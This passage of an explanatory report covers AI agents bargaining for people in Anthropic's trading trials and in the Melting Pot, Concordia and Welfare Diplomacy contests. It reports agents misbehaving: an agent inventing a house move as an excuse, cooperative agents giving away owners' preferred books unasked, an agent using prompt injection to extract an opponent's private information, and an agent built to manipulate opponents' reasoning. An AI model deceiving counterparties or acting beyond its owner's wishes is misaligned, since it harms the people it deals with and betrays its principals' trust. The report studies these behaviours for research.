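The fairness result is weaker evidence than it looks. If one end of the scale meant unfair to the seller and the other meant unfair to the buyer, a Haiku agent that sold for too little and paid too much would push the ratings in opposite directions, and the average would stay near 4.

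A better test is how participants ranked the runs, based on everything their agent had bought and sold in each. Twenty-eight of them had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other. Seventeen preferred the Opus run and eleven the Haiku run, a split that chance could easily produce. But with so few people, even if 70% of owners truly preferred the Opus result, the comparison would have missed that preference about half the time. Owners of weaker agents didn't complain much, but we can't conclude from the survey that they noticed nothing.

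They also had a better chance of noticing than most people would, because the survey showed them the results of all four runs, though not which models had produced them. A customer in a real market sees one price and can't compare it with another run of the same sale in which a stronger agent got $27 more for the bike.

On the other hand, these people had little reason to look closely. They had volunteered, the money was a gift from their employer, and they were dealing with colleagues. People negotiating a salary would probably study the result more carefully than people selling ping-pong balls. With about five deals per person in a single week, people also had little time to learn whose agent bargained hard and avoid it. Any harm a tough agent does to its owner's reputation would therefore hardly have shown up.

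The owners' instructions mattered much less than the model. One employee asked for an agent that colleagues would think of as nice, and another wanted his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers with aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher prices they had named in their interviews. Buyers with aggressive agents didn't pay less. This comparison is weaker than the one between models, because people chose their own instructions and Claude judged from the interviews which ones counted as aggressive.

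### Books after a five-minute chat

In Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, the researchers controlled the instructions too. In six offices, 201 employees each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then went onto a trading floor to pitch and swap the books. The participants also ranked ten books, and the researchers used these rankings to judge how accurately an agent captured its person's tastes and how good a result it got. The researchers could therefore rerun each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions without asking anyone to come back.

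Based on the short chat, an agent ranked a pair of books in the same order as its person 61% of the time. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. The researchers concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their people's tastes, and that the trading itself went well.

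Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were also told to make sure everybody got a book they liked. Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching from Haiku to Opus improved results by about six times as much. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their person had ranked lower so that no agent would leave without one.

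Those concessions may explain part of the ruthless agents' small lead. If the two kinds traded in the same market, a ruthless agent could take the better book that a cooperative one gave up, and that advantage would shrink if everyone sent a ruthless agent. The result doesn't contradict the success of warm agents in the MIT competition, because the cooperative agents in Project Swap were told to care about what strangers ended up with, which goes well beyond being friendly.

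### Duties to the client and to the other side

An agent that acts for somebody has to serve that person and also treat the other side decently. Claudius mostly failed to serve the people it worked for. The cooperative agents in Project Swap are harder to judge, because whether they served their owners depends on what their owners wanted. The employee who asked for a nice agent in Project Deal might have been glad to give up a favourite book so that a colleague got one. But an agent whose owner hadn't asked for this was being generous with something that wasn't its own.

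Several episodes went badly for the other side. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In Project Deal, two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, and one agent excused a late reply by saying it had been busy moving house. This was harmless, like Cicero's story about its girlfriend, but an agent that invents such details may also make false claims about the condition of a bike it is selling.

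Sometimes a single mistake harms both the shop and its customers. For a while in the first phase, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before answering helped both sides. Its quotes became more realistic, which improved the shop's margins and gave customers more reliable delivery dates. Honesty about terms usually helps an agent meet its duties to both its principal and the customers, at least when the principal wants them to return.

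The duties conflict over price. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome for the other party. The report relied on unnamed people who knew of the work, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to Colliander, one idea the company had explored was to have the user sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

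Such a document would settle whether an agent may trade away its owner's first choice to please a stranger. It would also give an agent like Claudius something to check forged minutes against. It would do less to protect the other party, who hasn't signed anything. Lawyers have separate obligations to the opposing side. They generally may not lie to it, even if their client wants them to, but they don't have to get it a good price. A similar rule for agents would prohibit the invented house move. It wouldn't have closed the price gap in Project Deal if, as the ruby example suggests, Opus gained mainly by asking for more.

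Anthropic was also weighing how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation. In its own trials the agents never checked, and one question would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard. But an agent that asks about every offer saves its user little time, and a rival's agent may buy the item before the user answers.

A third question was how agents can be suspicious enough of each other without becoming "paranoid". Claudius was sometimes too trusting and sometimes too suspicious. It trusted the forged minutes, but in the first phase it threatened to find another restocking service after Andon Labs pointed out that an employee it claimed to have spoken to didn't exist. Other agents will also try to exploit misplaced trust. In one of the negotiations that Vaccaro ran, an agent tried to extract private information from its opponent by prompt injection, which means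 putting instructions in a message in the hope that the model reading it will obey them.

Project Swap suggests that AI agents may need rules like those for human intermediaries, together with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. An American stockbroker, for example, has to seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. An agent that agrees with its client on 61% of pairs might be good enough for a summer book but not for a job offer.

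Certification could set a minimum standard, but it wouldn't make agents equal. Vaccaro told the Financial Times that powerful models could give bargaining skill to people who have never been able to afford a representative, or widen the gap if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most money. People with weaker agents might not object, because those in Project Deal complained little even when a survey showed them all four results. Telling both parties which model represents each of them would at least give them a reason to check the price more carefully.

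## Contests that score cooperative competence

In each of Anthropic's trials, the company's models dealt mostly with its own staff, so the results provide little evidence of how the agents would do with other partners. A contest can test this better, because the organisers can put every agent in the same situations with the same strangers. Two large contests, in 2023 and 2024, tried to measure what their organisers call cooperative intelligence, which is nearly the same as cooperative competence, but it proved hard to score in both.

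### The Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest in which teams built agents for four simple video games. The Cooperative AI Foundation, one of the sponsors, reports 672 submissions from 117 teams. The games had seven to 16 players, who could not send messages. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean, and players can't pick apples while cleaning. In Territory: Rooms, players claim walls that earn them points, and can shoot each other out of the game. The other two were a prisoner's dilemma played in an arena and a game about agreeing on which colour of berry to plant.

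In each test, one team's agents shared the game with bots that the organisers had trained to behave in particular ways. Some bots cleaned the river only when others did, and some cooperated until a player defected once, then never cooperated again. Sometimes the team's agents were in the majority and had to keep cooperation going when free riders visited. At other times they were the visitors and had to fit in with the bots' habits, such as taking turns to clean.

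An agent needs both tests because its effect depends on how many others behave like it. An agent that only picks apples does well as a lone visitor among bots that clean, but if most of the players are copies of it, hardly anyone cleans and the apples stop growing.

The score was the average return of the team's own agents, rescaled against agents from earlier research:

score = (team's return − worst earlier agent's return) / (best earlier agent's return − worst earlier agent's return)

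A score above 1 therefore beats the best earlier agent. The bots' returns didn't count.

Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers held back another 51 for the final evaluation. Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored above 1 across those 51, so some agents coped with bots they had not trained with. But the test was easier than a fully unseen one, because for ten days beforehand teams had received scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and could adjust their agents in response. The organisers also suspected afterwards that the held-out scenarios were too similar to the public ones.

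### A winner that recognised its own copies

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of training its agents, and improved the rules by watching what went wrong.

In Territory: Rooms, the agents began with a fixed routine of turning and firing a beam that claims walls. Any neighbour that didn't do the same had to be one of the organisers' bots. The agents then claimed the bots' walls and tried to shoot the bots while staying out of their range. In Clean Up, the agents first lined up along a wall, and the two nearest the water started cleaning. Each of the two left to pick apples once it had seen enough other players in the river. If the bots cleaned whenever somebody else did, an agent could start cleaning and leave the bots to finish.

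The score encouraged this behaviour. Suppose two of a team's agents and one bot would each earn 10 points by leaving each other alone. If the agents shoot the bot and divide its territory, they might earn 15 each. The team's score rises from 10 to 15, although the three players' total is still 30.

Trivedi and colleagues chose scenarios in which an agent could reach its goals while also helping others, but didn't always need to help. They found that high-scoring teams often left the bots with low returns, especially when the agents followed hand-written rules. The top two teams also did very well in a few games and badly in others. They could still rank highly because scores were averaged across games, and scores of 2, 2, 0.4 and 0.4 average 1.2, which beats a steady 1.1 in all four games. In hindsight, the organisers would have ranked the teams separately in each game and used several measures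 of welfare. They also suggest tracking what happens to the bots.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results to estimate each entry's abilities. They labelled the scenarios by the kinds of cooperation they required and assumed that an agent is more likely to succeed the more its ability exceeds what the scenario requires. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no cooperative abilities, and some entries with lower scores appeared to be better at cooperating. The estimates depend on the labels, which the researchers say need improvement, but they are consistent with what the organisers saw in the recordings.

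### Language-model agents among strangers

The 2024 contest replaced the video games with stories. In Concordia, a simulation framework from Google DeepMind, agents describe their intended actions in ordinary language, and a language model acting as a game master decides what happens. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* lists promise-keeping, reciprocity, compromise and choosing partners among the skills the contest was meant to test.

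*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a contest. In the contest's scenarios, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, friends chose a pub, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The organisers tried to close the gap in Melting Pot's scoring by designing scenarios in which an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides. They also included some uncooperative partners, so an agent that trusted everybody would do badly.

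Every agent ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters, so the 25 teams that submitted a final agent competed on the code around the model. That code might keep a memory of past events or have the model predict what others would do. The teams didn't know the final scenarios or partners in advance.

The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0, the worst possible result in a scenario, to 1, the best. Only five did clearly better than a simple baseline called the "rational agent". Several teams said their agents had scored much higher during development, which suggests that they had tuned the agents to the practice scenarios. The results are weak evidence of what current models could do, since Gemma 2 sometimes failed to produce a relevant answer.

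Smith and colleagues found that agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. These drops are hard to attribute to particular skills. For example, the organisers labelled four of the five settings, all but haggling, as requiring persuasion, so the estimate for persuasion partly reflects whatever else made haggling different.

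The five best agents and the baseline then played each other in a final. The table gives their ratings under Elo, a system borrowed from chess that compares how often players finish ahead of each other.

| Agent | How it worked | Rating before the final | Rating in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | Looked for common ground while keeping track of its own profit | 1564 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent | Worked out the situation, then asked the model for advice as a "trusted advisor" | 1577 | 1538 |
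| Loss-aversion agent | Chose the action with the smallest expected loss | 1562 | 1533 |
| super_agent | Considered what each of the others was thinking and avoided risk | 1566 | 1476 |
| Rational agent | Baseline | 1477 | 1459 |
| MegaMind | Switched between "expert" personalities to counter its opponents | 1588 | 1433 |

MegaMind went from first place to last when its partners changed, and the agent that had been in fourth place won. Part of this reversal is noise. Before the final, MegaMind led the eventual winner by 24 points, a margin that predicts finishing ahead in only about 53% of comparisons. Three other ways of combining the final's results put MegaMind fourth. All the methods agreed on the top three, so the winner's success in the final doesn't depend on which method the organisers used.

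### When the ranking depends on the partners

An agent can change rank like this without changing its behavior. Suppose three agents bargain over how to divide 100 points. Fair offers an even split but gives in under pressure. Tough demands most of the points, and two Tough agents rarely reach a deal. Firm also offers an even split but usually refuses Tough's demands, even though it then gets nothing. The table shows what each agent earns on average.

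| Agent | Partner is Fair | Partner is Tough | Partner is Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Tough | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Firm | 50 | 20 | 50 |

Tough wins with 70 points if all the partners are Fair, but comes last if they are all Tough or all Firm. The organiser who picks the partners therefore has a large influence on who wins. Melting Pot and Concordia dealt with this by using many kinds of partner and keeping some of them secret, but someone still had to decide how many of each kind to include.

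In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied which partners an agent would meet if everybody could choose the agent that served them best. They had language models and other programs negotiate over how to divide items that each side valued differently. They then treated the choice of agent as a game in itself and looked for its equilibria, which are mixes of agents in which nobody would gain by switching to another agent.

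Suppose every agent is either Fair or Tough, and a fraction x are Fair. A Fair agent averages 50x + 30(1 − x) points, and a Tough one averages 70x + 10(1 − x). Both average 40 points when x is one half. An agent scores more by switching to Tough when x is above one half, and by switching to Fair when x is below it.

Firm would average only 35 points in that mix, so a contest with those partners would rank it last. But if everybody used Firm, each would get 50 points, and anyone who switched to Tough would drop to 20. The analysis can show this only if somebody has thought of Firm and entered it, because an equilibrium is calculated only from the agents in the table.

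Smithline and colleagues judged each agent by its regret, which is how much a person would lose by using it instead of the best available agent when everyone else's choices followed the equilibrium. They also measured the total value of the deals and whether either side would have preferred the other's share. Among nine versions of language models, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o combined value and fairness best and were the hardest to exploit. A simple program that bargained rigidly exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models of the time. The models made fewer obvious mistakes when the prompt gave them more strategic advice.

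Other researchers have used similar methods. When Crandall's group compared 25 algorithms in 2018, it let the successful ones multiply in a simulated population. *CoopEval* (2026) includes payoff tables for a game in which each player picks a language model to play for it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funded the Michigan group, says that its measures should reward agents for being competent at promoting others' welfare as well as for caring about it. In the espresso machine sale, a kind agent acting for the dealer might offer delivery next month for $850, which leaves the café $150 better off and the dealer $50. A more competent agent might find out that the café is in a hurry and offer delivery this week for $1,100. Each side then gains $200, so the café is better off even though it pays more.

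### Rising in rank by hurting a rival

A contest that ranks agents against the partners they have just played gives them a reason to lower each other's scores. Suppose each of four agents plays one match against every other. The table shows what the agent in each row earns.

| Agent | Against P | Against Q | Against R | Against S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 10 | 9 | 9 | 28 |
| Q | 10 | – | 10 | 10 | 30 |
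| R | 8 | 8 | – | 8 | 24 |
| S | 7 | 7 | 7 | – | 21 |

In a tournament of four agents, Q wins with 30 points and P comes second with 28. Suppose P instead gives up 1 point in its match with Q to destroy 5 of Q's points. P's total falls to 27 and Q's to 25, so P wins the tournament. P has earned less than before and the four agents together have lost 6 points, but anyone who looks only at the ranking will conclude that P is the best agent.

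In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposes that organisers remove the incentive for spite by dividing the agents into two groups at random. Each agent plays only members of the other group, and the organisers rank it only against members of its own.

If P and R are in one group and Q and S in the other, P earns 10 against Q and 9 against S, for a total of 19, while R earns 16. P could still attack Q, but its own total would fall to 18 and its rank wouldn't improve, since Q is ranked in the other group. If P and Q are in the same group, they never meet.

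This remedy gives each agent fewer opponents. With 40 agents, each would play 20 others instead of 39. If the choice of opponents is the main source of error, the error in an agent's average score grows by about 40%. The remedy also fails if outsiders compare scores across the groups and declare one overall winner. The organisers could publish only the ranks, but then readers couldn't tell how close the scores were.

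Oesterheld guesses that spite matters little in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without losing many points yourself. It also matters less when there are many agents, because a random opponent is rarely a close rival. But if only two agents have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other, their match becomes a game of pure conflict.

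Melting Pot avoided this problem because the teams' agents never met each other, but in Concordia's final, agents were ranked against the agents they played. One Concordia entrant described the contest as a "zero-sum competitive environment" and built an agent to manipulate its opponents' reasoning by repeating altered versions of their statements.

Dividing the agents into groups removes the incentive to hurt a rival to improve one's rank, but an agent may still gain by hurting a partner. Melting Pot's winner would still have shot the bots to take their territory.

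### Making peace count in the score

In ordinary Diplomacy, no agreement can make all seven players better off. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the scoring so that one can. At the end of each year, players receive one point for every supply centre they control beyond their number of military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years without declaring a winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

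Suppose two neighbours each have five centres and five units, so neither earns any points. If both disband four units, each earns 4 points a year. But one of them could instead keep its army for another year, take the other's four undefended centres and then disband all but one unit. It would earn 8 points a year from then on, and its neighbour would earn nothing.

The two players together get 8 points a year after either peace or conquest, so total welfare doesn't distinguish the two outcomes. Mukobi and colleagues therefore multiply the players' points, much as the Nash bargaining solution multiplies gains from a deal. Peace scores 4 × 4 = 16, and conquest scores 8 × 0 = 0.

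Scoring by total welfare can even reward an agent for letting itself be exploited. In ten rounds of the parcel traders' prisoner's dilemma against a partner that always defects, an agent that always cooperates gets 0 points and its partner gets 50. Tit-for-tat loses the first round and then defects, which gives it 9 points and its partner 14. The agent that always cooperates therefore wins on total welfare, 50 to 23, while tit-for-tat wins on the product of the two scores, 126 to 0.

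Multiplying the players' scores doesn't show how an agent would respond to an attack if it plays only with copies of itself. Agents that disarm immediately and trust everybody do very well together. Mukobi and colleagues tested responses to attack separately, using an exploiter that behaved like the other agents until those agents had few units left or three years had passed. It then switched to a program trained for ordinary Diplomacy and started conquering. Near the end of the game, or once it had taken enough centres, it disarmed again to collect points.

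GPT-4 achieved the highest welfare of the models tested when it played with copies of itself, while many of the others did no better than random moves. But a single exploiter could take advantage of the peaceful agents. They disarmed next to openly aggressive neighbours, didn't organise a joint defence, and kept describing the attacker as peaceful long after the attacks had begun. With two exploiters, the less successful one gained less than a lone exploiter did, because the two had to share what they took.

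A simplified version of the game shows why deterrence matters. If all the players wait until the final year to disarm, they are safe from attack but earn points only once. They would all earn more by disarming earlier, but a player could then rearm and seize undefended centres. Early peace is stable only if the other players would join together to punish this and have time to do so. An agreement to disarm exactly two years before the end can fail because the game would finish before the others could retaliate.

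The experiments used models from 2023 and only five games per condition. A later project at New York University, funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation, planned to use Welfare Diplomacy to test whether agents can form stable coalitions with unfamiliar partners and withstand exploiters.

The more recent *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models. More capable models created more value together but also took more from weaker partners, so total value can rise even when they are exploited. Replacing a weak agent with a strong one didn't guarantee that everyone would be at least as well off. The gap in ability mattered less when agents bargained over treaties than when they divided items or a budget.

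### Partners who are not people

None of these designs included people as partners. Suppose a contest's artificial partners accept any split of 100 points that gives them something. An agent that demands 80 points averages 80, and one that asks for 55 averages 55. If people accept the demand for 80 points 40% of the time and the request for 55 points 90% of the time, the agents average 32 and about 50 points, so the contest's winner does worse with people.

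Artificial partners can also be too generous, as the GPT-4o agents were in the trading game that Qian and colleagues studied. An agent tuned to such partners might wait for offers that people seldom make.

The Concordia organisers tried to make their background characters more realistic by basing them on common human patterns, such as stubbornness, naive altruism and cooperating only with those who cooperate. That gives an agent more kinds of partner to cope with, but a language model playing a stubborn merchant may give way at a different point than a stubborn person would. The characters also can't show how people would react to learning that an agent is a machine. People often make lower offers when they know this. Welfare Diplomacy is a new game without a community of experienced players to test agents against.

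The most direct check would be to have people play with some of the agents after a contest and see whether the ranking holds. The organisers would have to include agents from the middle and bottom of the ranking, because testing only the winners would show whether people cooperate with those agents, but not whether the contest had eliminated others that people would have preferred.
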